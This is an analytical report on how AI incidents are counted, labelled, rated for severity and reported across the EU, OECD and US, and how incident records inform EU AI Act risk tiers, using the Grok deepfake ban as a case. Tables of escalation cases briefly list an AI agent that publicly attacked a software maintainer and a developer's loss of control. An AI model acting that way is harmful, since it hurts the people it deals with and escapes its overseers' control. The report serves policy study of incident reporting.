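Suppose a faulty update to a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants across four EU countries. An engineer would count one incident, because there was one fault. The provider might have to report to four national authorities, because the European Commission's draft guidance calls for a report to the authority of each country where the incident occurred. A body that handles individual complaints could count 1,000 incidents.

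A count of incidents and a count of people affected are useful for different purposes, but a reader who does not know which one a country uses could misjudge the total by a factor of 1,000. For example, Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 describes a single AI Incident Database entry that covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom the platform's automated moderation reportedly banned over harmless images. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, including whether to count a fault again each time it recurs or each time another company deploys the same model.

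Authorities could count faults, reports and people harmed separately by giving each fault one shared identifier, linking each country's report to it and recording the number of people harmed. The Commission's draft reporting form has a space for each authority's own reference number but none for a shared one. It also has a space for the system's number in the EU database, which could help to link reports about the same product.

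### News coverage, language and dates

The two largest public collections grow at very different rates. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and its numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, so it added roughly 600 in 13 months. The OECD's monitor added roughly 1,600 incidents and hazards in ten weeks, growing from about 17,930 around the end of September 2026, according to the OECD, to about 19,565 in early December.

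Even the monitor's yearly rate is uncertain. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives an average of around 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or about 3,700 and 11,000 a year. The OECD also switched to language models for classification in November 2024 and is relabelling older records, so a change between years may reflect the new method.

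The monitor can count one event twice. It attaches news articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A fatal crash in March and the court ruling on it in November could therefore be counted as two incidents. The monitor also generates its summary when it adds the event, so the summary may still name the software as the cause after investigators have ruled it out.

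Dates cause a different problem in the AI Incident Database. Atherton's list includes the case of a British man who reportedly lost £140,000 to a deepfake scam. Editors added the case in mid-2026 but dated it January 2020. A chart by incident date would count it in 2020, so totals for past years keep growing as editors find old cases. A chart by date of entry would partly reflect how much work the editors did in each period.

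Some researchers compare incidents with the amount of AI news instead. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD's monitor, reported that incidents were increasing but remained a stable share of AI-related events. The monitor's website says the share has fallen. Neither result measures safety, because the amount of news is a poor substitute for exposure. If incidents rose from 300 to 400 while AI-related events rose from 30,000 to 50,000, mostly because companies sold stock, the share would fall from 1% to 0.8% even if no system had become safer.

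Language also affects which incidents reach a database. A deepfake of a famous actor may make the news worldwide, while one of a popular preacher in Indonesia may appear only in the local press. The AI Incident Database (2026) explains that scammers often impersonate someone familiar to local people, so reports in languages other than English are very important. Marko Grobelnik, who helps lead the OECD's expert group, said that the monitor needed to cover more languages, according to *The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy*, an undated student blog from Malmö University. These are reasons to expect a bias towards English-speaking countries, but nobody has a complete list of incidents from which to calculate its size.

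### Whether two people would choose the same label

Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may label the same incident differently, which is one reason the AI Incident Database uses several labelling schemes. Few figures exist on how often trained labellers agree. Without them, it is hard to know whether one country has more serious incidents than another or just stricter labellers.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Suppose two people each label 10 of 100 incidents as serious but agree on only five of those. They also agree that 85 incidents are not serious, so they agree on 90 out of 100. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is much lower:

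κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Each person's list of serious incidents leaves out half the incidents on the other's list. If they worked for different governments, each would report ten serious incidents, and the totals would match.

As with risk tiers, an inexpensive test would be to have several authorities label the same 200 incidents independently. They would need better definitions if they disagreed about the type of harm, and better evidence if they disagreed about what happened.

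### Severity scales

Agreement on labels would not help much if countries used different scales, and existing ones measure different things.

| Scale | Levels | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster | Whether harm happened, and how bad it was or could be |
| EU AI Act | Serious or not | Whether one of four listed harms occurred |
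| California's catastrophic risk | Above or below the threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital security in finance | Thresholds on several measures | Clients affected, duration, countries and cost |
| Five-level scale used by Gomez and colleagues | Up to severe (4) and catastrophic (5) | The harm in each category, scored separately |

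The last two rows draw on *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which tests rules for deciding which incidents need an international response.

The OECD's levels do not form a single ranking of severity. A chatbot that could help someone poison a city's water is a serious hazard, while one that has cost a customer €20 is an incident. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and averaging them would rate the €20 loss as worse.

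California's threshold is easy to check but far too high for most events. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but involves neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage. DORA has lower thresholds on several measures, such as 100,000 clients or 10% of users, 24 hours, two EU countries and €100,000. These suit financial companies, which know how many clients they have, but would be harder to apply to a downloadable model whose developer does not know who uses it.

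Psychological harm fits poorly on most scales. Gomez and colleagues scored sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4, and the scale had no rule for combining the scores. The researchers also propose adjusting severity for vulnerable victims, because the same chatbot message can do more harm to someone with psychosis. This makes sense for choosing a response, but a database should also keep the original score. Otherwise, a country that records more about its victims will appear to have worse incidents.

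### Three reporting forms

Standard forms could remove some of these differences. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's version in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, product recall portal and framework for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others to fill gaps.

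Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date and country are optional, even though the country was one of the 10 criteria that most of the sources shared. A report that fills in every mandatory field could therefore be useless for comparing countries or years. Perset and colleagues wanted a form that anyone could fill in, including members of the public, who may not know which model a chatbot uses. But most people know roughly when and where something happened to them, and the form could let them answer "unknown". Governments that adopt the framework may make more criteria mandatory.

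In a 2025 brief for CSET, Dixon and Frase propose components for mandatory reports that companies would fill in. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for reports under Article 73.

| Information | OECD framework | Dixon and Frase | Commission's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Can go under "hazard" | Included | No category |
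| Date | Optional | Start and end | Incident, detection and when the provider realised it had to report |
| Place | Country, optional | City, state and country | Country, through the authority receiving the report |
| System | Name and version, optional | Documents describing the system, model and data | Name, purpose, software version and EU database number |
| AI's role | Mandatory, with listed options | Technical and other factors | Likely cause in free text, then root cause |
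| Type of harm | Mandatory, seven kinds | The same seven kinds | Eight boxes, mostly based on the Act |
| Severity | Mandatory, five levels | Seven factors but no scale | No separate scale |
| Number harmed | Optional | Estimate of everyone harmed | "Estimated number of users affected" |
| Earlier safeguards | No separate field | Included | No separate field |
| Response | Optional | Included | Actions taken and further investigations planned |
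| Total uses | No field | No component | No field |

The OECD's form and CSET's components list the same kinds of harm, so those labels transfer easily. Converting a Commission report to the OECD's form can lose detail. A death and a serious injury get the same mandatory labels, "physical" for type of harm and "serious incident" for severity. An optional field distinguishes deaths from injuries, but it may be blank. The difference matters in the EU, where a provider has less time to report a death than an injury.

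The Commission's question about "users affected" can leave out the people harmed. When a hiring tool harms applicants, for example, its user is the employer. One provider might therefore enter "1 user" and another "1,000 applicants" for the same kind of event. Other fields, such as batch number and firmware version, suit a medical device better than a hiring tool.

None of the three covers total use. The OECD's optional field for how widely a system is deployed comes closest, with choices ranging from a pilot project to use across several countries. Dixon and Frase include "exposed population size", but define it as the number of people harmed rather than the number who could have been harmed.

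The European Commission says it seeks to align its reporting with the OECD's framework wherever possible. In November 2025 it also published a separate form for general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, so even EU reports will come in at least two formats.

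### Declaring a phase instead of a rate

Health agencies have dealt with similar gaps for decades. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they never knew the exact number of infections but still had to decide whether an outbreak was growing. Abraham and colleagues propose that experts make the same kind of judgment about each type of AI incident by declaring which of six phases it is in.

| Phase | Meaning |
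|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a steady, high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
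| Rare, mitigated | Safeguards keep incidents few and mild |

The experts start with the recorded incidents. Software corrects the incident count for reporting delays, divides it by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention where needed. It then suggests a phase, which the experts check against what they know about the technology and where people use it.

The software did badly on its own in the test on self-driving cars. Phases based on the AI Incident Database matched those based on California's crash reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). More than half of the months could not match, because the database had no incidents in them while California had collisions in every month.

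Abraham and colleagues then read the database's reports and worked out when the main fleets had arrived in California or left. Waymo's first incident there dates from February 2016 and Cruise's from June 2022, and Cruise stopped operating after a crash in October 2023. These dates explain the data better than the software did, but they mostly identify changes in exposure rather than danger. Reading the crash reports also does not test whether independent experts who had not seen them would reach the same conclusions.

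Deepfakes have no official record to check against. The researchers measured exposure using the "stars", or bookmarks, given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They analysed 296 incidents and found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The rise remained when they changed the model's settings. But stars are a weak measure of use, since people can bookmark a tool without using it or make deepfakes with an app that is not on GitHub.

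The choice of phase for deepfakes also depended on judgment. The six-phase rules put deepfakes in "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic, unmitigated" because no measure had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. A government could respond very differently to these two labels, so it would help if experts published the software's result along with their reasons for overruling it.

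This is still better than treating a rising count as proof of rising danger. The *Guardian* called the AI Incident Database's blog post a "study" in its story on deepfake fraud. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the public wants such judgments. A panel that states its evidence and doubts could meet that demand more responsibly than a headline number.

### Deciding which incidents need an international response

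Some incidents require other countries to act before anyone has comparable statistics. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for identifying them:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military uses.
3. The incident is of a kind that always needs immediate escalation: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control.
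4. It shares a cause with recent incidents, in which case officials assess them together.
5. It has caused severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind.
6. Containing it requires several countries to work together.
7. It has caused permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

Officials can then escalate the incident, send an alert or take no international action. The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth follows DORA, which requires financial companies to combine incidents with the same root cause.

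The researchers applied the criteria to ten cases.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | A platform's exposed database; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
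| No international action | An alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The deepfake case shows why it matters to assess related incidents together. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Thousands of images an hour from the same product could justify contacting another government, even if a single image might not. However, the EU's and California's rules mostly treat incidents one at a time.

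These results are a useful check for gaps, but they are not evidence that the criteria work in general. The same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and applied the criteria to them, and there was no independent list of correct answers. The two cases that did not reach level 4 in any category still ended in escalation because the researchers judged the combined harm to be severe. Officials in another country might have judged it differently.

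The criteria also work poorly for ongoing harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Always escalating this would produce a permanent alarm, but never escalating it would mean ignoring the harm. The researchers suggest reporting unusual changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. For example, if the normal level were 700 per million users and the tolerance 20%, a company would report anything above 840. But people can have these symptoms for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so neither OpenAI's estimate nor a rise would prove that the chatbot was the cause.

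### What EU regulators may share abroad

An authority that decides to warn another country may hold trade secrets or details that could help attackers. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. They must have an adequate confidentiality agreement with the other country and follow any relevant trade and international agreements.

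If an AI system fails in a Spanish hospital and a Canadian hospital uses the same version, Spanish officials could send the technical report to Canada under such an agreement. Without one, they could still publish a general warning, but the Canadian engineers might not get the logs they need to find the fault. Article 78(5) permits sharing but does not require it, and it does not require the other country to send its own reports in return.

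### The case against one form for everyone

Full harmonisation would make records easier to compare, but regulators enforcing different laws need different facts. An authority that may recall a medical device needs the serial number and software version. One that investigates a hiring tool needs to know how many men and women applied and how many of each the tool shortlisted. A form with every field any regulator might want would be far too long for a company with two days to report.

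Perset and colleagues designed the OECD's framework to complement national systems rather than replace them. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between definitions and taxonomies. Legal definitions determine who must report, so conflicts between them cause trouble and countries eventually have to reconcile them. Several taxonomies can coexist, since an engineer may want incidents grouped by cause and a doctor may want them grouped by injury.

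Countries could instead agree on a short set of common fields and add their own questions. The common fields would need to cover the date, country, system and version, type of harm, number of people harmed, whether the event was a near miss, and an identifier shared by all reports of the same fault. Even this would require some agreement on definitions, because a country that does not collect near misses cannot fill in that field just by changing its form.

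Providers should report exposure separately from incidents, so that they don't have to calculate a year's total use during an emergency. They could report it annually, as California's self-driving car companies do with their mileage. Many would object that competitors could use these figures to learn how well a product sells. A regulator could keep the figures confidential and publish the number of incidents per million uses. It would also have to withhold the total number of incidents, because anyone could combine the two numbers to work out total use.

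## Using incident records to change rules and risk tiers

Lawmakers can learn from even incomplete records that they put a use of AI in the wrong tier. In the EU, the European Commission can change the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. To add a new ban, Parliament and the Council must amend the Act itself. The review dates below come from the Commission's *Article 112* page.

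| Change | Who makes it | Required review |
|---|---|---|
| Add, modify or remove a high-risk use within the eight existing areas | Commission | Every year |
| Add or extend an area | Parliament and Council | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Add or remove a banned practice | Parliament and Council | Every year |
| Add systems to those with transparency duties | Parliament and Council | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |

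### Changing the list of high-risk uses

According to the *Article 7* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria when judging the risk, including how widely people use the system, whether a person can override it and how reversible the harm is.

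One criterion in Article 7 covers harm that the system has already caused and "significant concerns" about likely harm. The evidence can include reports or documented allegations submitted to national authorities. A near miss could therefore count, even though Article 73 does not require providers to report it. Article 7 sets no minimum number of incidents and no formula for weighing them against the other criteria.

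Removing a use from the high-risk list is harder to justify from incident records than adding one. The Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. A low incident count over a few years would not establish either point, since the duties on high-risk systems might have kept the harm down.

A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. The power may not be usable yet, because Parliament and the Council postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7. For listed uses, that part applies only from 2 December 2027. The Commission's first five-year term for using the power began in August 2024, so two-thirds of it will have passed by then. The term renews automatically unless Parliament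 or the Council objects.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first yearly review of the bans and high-risk uses. It was due in August 2025, but the Commission did not send it to the Council until 20 May 2026.

The Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had listed from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as copyright law. About 10% involved regulated products, and others involved only transparency rules or described harm that had not happened. That left about 30% of the incidents, or 1,100, for closer analysis. Two-thirds of these raised questions about the bans and one-third about the high-risk areas. The Commission gave few exact figures because the monitor's short summaries often lacked the facts needed to classify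 an incident.

The review found one potential gap in the bans: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It recommended no immediate change to Annex III but marked several uses for monitoring, including political disinformation and mental-health chatbots.

The chatbots show how the first condition in Article 7 can block a change. The Commission found that most of them fit none of the listed uses, and none of the eight areas clearly covers them. If no area covers them, the Commission cannot add them on its own, however many deaths the records list. Parliament and the Council would first have to create or extend an area.

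### How Grok led to a ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a new image-editing feature. Within days, people on the social media platform X were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and girls. The dates below come mainly from The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

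| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Commission misses the deadline for its first review |
| 19 November 2025 | It proposes the Omnibus, without a ban on such images |
| Late December 2025 | xAI releases Grok's image-editing feature |
| 15 January 2026 | 57 members of the European Parliament call for a ban |
| 10–11 March | The Council adds a ban to its position, and a deal in Parliament includes one too |
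| 7 May | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 20 May | The Commission's review reports the gap |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the final text |
| 24 July | The law appears in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

The law came about seven months after the feature was released, and the ban applied four months after that. This was fast for EU legislation, but only because a suitable bill, the Omnibus, was already under negotiation. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block it unless it included the ban. They probably had more leverage than usual, because without the Omnibus the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August. If the scandal had happened a year later, a ban might have had to wait for a new proposal.

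Other authorities acted sooner with powers they already had. Reuters reported that Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by late January (Foo and Tabahriti, 2026). On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

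Not everyone agreed that the AI Act needed a ban. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought that existing laws were enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. But in March the Commission confirmed to members of Parliament that the AI Act did not prohibit these systems, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). The Act already banned AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour, but an image generator does not manipulate the person it depicts. Virkkunen's view and the Commission's reply are compatible because the platform law covers what X must do about illegal content, while the new ban applies to the AI system itself.

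### The evidence lawmakers had

Several groups tried to measure the harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in 11 days and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, counting only images of women. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% of another sample of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

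These figures do not measure how many images the new law would have prevented. For adults, the ban covers realistic images of intimate parts or sexual activity but excludes partial nudity that shows neither. An edited photograph of a woman in a bikini could therefore count as sexualised in a study and still fall outside the ban.

Incident databases seem to have played little part in the political decision. The 57 members of Parliament wrote their letter a week before the date on the OECD monitor's entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). In that entry, some 3 million images count as one event. Parliament's briefing for a January debate, *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), refers to a scandal over reports about X. The part of the law that explains the ban mentions the "widespread use" of such systems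 but cites no database or count.

The older records could have mattered more. The Commission's review covered incidents up to May 2025, which already included sexual deepfakes of real people. If the Commission had finished on time and reached the same conclusion, lawmakers would have known about the gap four months before xAI released the feature. But the Commission may have examined this gap more closely because of Grok.

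The case did help show what a ban had to cover. A ban limited to apps intended for undressing people might have missed a general assistant such as Grok. The final text also bans the sale of a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce these images without significant technical modification. A deployer that uses an AI system to make such images breaks the ban even if the provider's safeguards were adequate. People who make them for private, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, so this part of the ban does not cover them, although criminal law may.

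### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

US road-safety regulators can act on incident reports without moving a technology to a new tier. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing general order that requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving vehicles and vehicles with driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because the system switched off right before impact.

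NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect in June 2025.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
| Minor crash of a self-driving vehicle | Monthly report for any property damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only serious result is that a vehicle needs towing | Report | No report |

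The new rules save companies work on minor events, but they also mean that report counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable. Part of any drop in reports after that date would come from the new thresholds.

An investigation of Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, shows why minor crashes are worth recording. NHTSA opened it in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo's cars hitting objects such as gates and chains, or apparently disobeying traffic controls. Waymo updated its software by the end of 2024 and formally recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025. The collisions with gates and chains injured no one, but a car that fails to recognise a chain across a road could hurt someone at a higher speed.

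The quality of the reports depends on what companies disclose. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

A fault in one company's product usually calls for a recall, which fixes only that product. Adding a use to Annex III puts the duties of a higher tier on every provider of systems for that use. The case for doing so is stronger if several providers' systems cause the same kind of harm and those duties would have helped to prevent it.

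### What a clean record can prove

A record without incidents puts a limit on how dangerous a system can be, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate it. If each use has the same probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

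After 10,000 uses of an AI system without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If hospitals then used the system on a million patients, it could harm 300 of them. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million uses without harm.

The formula assumes that someone would notice and record every harm. If only one harm in ten is recorded, the bound is ten times as high, or 30 in 10,000. The formula also assumes that future uses resemble past ones. A hospital can learn little from ten thousand summer patients about how the system will perform in a winter flu epidemic, and a software update can make the old record irrelevant.

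Incident records are almost useless for estimating the risk of rare disasters. An AI system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going a decade without one. Regulators have to judge such a system by other evidence, including tests of what it can do and near misses that reveal weak safeguards.

In its review, the Commission decided against listing AI systems that people use to teach themselves, partly because it found no incidents involving them. These systems may well be harmless, but the monitor contains mostly events that the press covered. Nobody counted how often people had used the systems either, so there is no value of *n* to put into the formula.

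### Visible harms and quiet ones

Using incident records to set priorities favours harms that are easy to see. A sexualised picture of a real person has an obvious victim, and anyone on X could find examples. But a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's software may never learn that software was involved.

In the Commission's review, the analysis of incidents drew attention to sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation, while concerns about tenant screening and debt collection came from a public consultation with 547 responses. The Commission decided to monitor tenant screening and debt collection for evidence of actual harm before considering any change.

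Evidence for moving a use of AI into the high-risk tier may be slow to arrive, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires incident reports only about systems already in that tier. Evidence about other uses has to come from elsewhere. An authority could, for example, re-examine a random sample of 500 rejected rental applications. If it found 50 clear mistakes, it would probably learn more about tenant screening than it could from a database built on press reports.

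Press coverage is a poor way to choose which AI harm gets the next law. This does not mean that lawmakers were wrong to ban the images. The harm was severe, and a review of all known AI harms might have ranked it near the top.

### Treating incidents as a reason to look

Defenders of incident records can accept these limits and still argue that incidents should prompt a review rather than decide its result. Article 7 formally works this way, since past harm is only one of its eleven criteria. Reviewers can check whether the event happened as reported, how many people use such systems and whether another law already deals with the problem. They can also look for similar harms that nobody reported. A review might find that a death resulted from a fault in one product, or that a near miss resulted from a weakness shared by many systems and justifies stricter rules for all of them.

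A review can become a way to postpone a decision. The Commission's first review came more than nine months late and deferred most of the concerns it flagged to further monitoring. A fixed deadline would help, as would publishing what evidence would be enough to change each tier. Authorities can also act against a dangerous product during a review, as some governments did when they temporarily blocked Grok.
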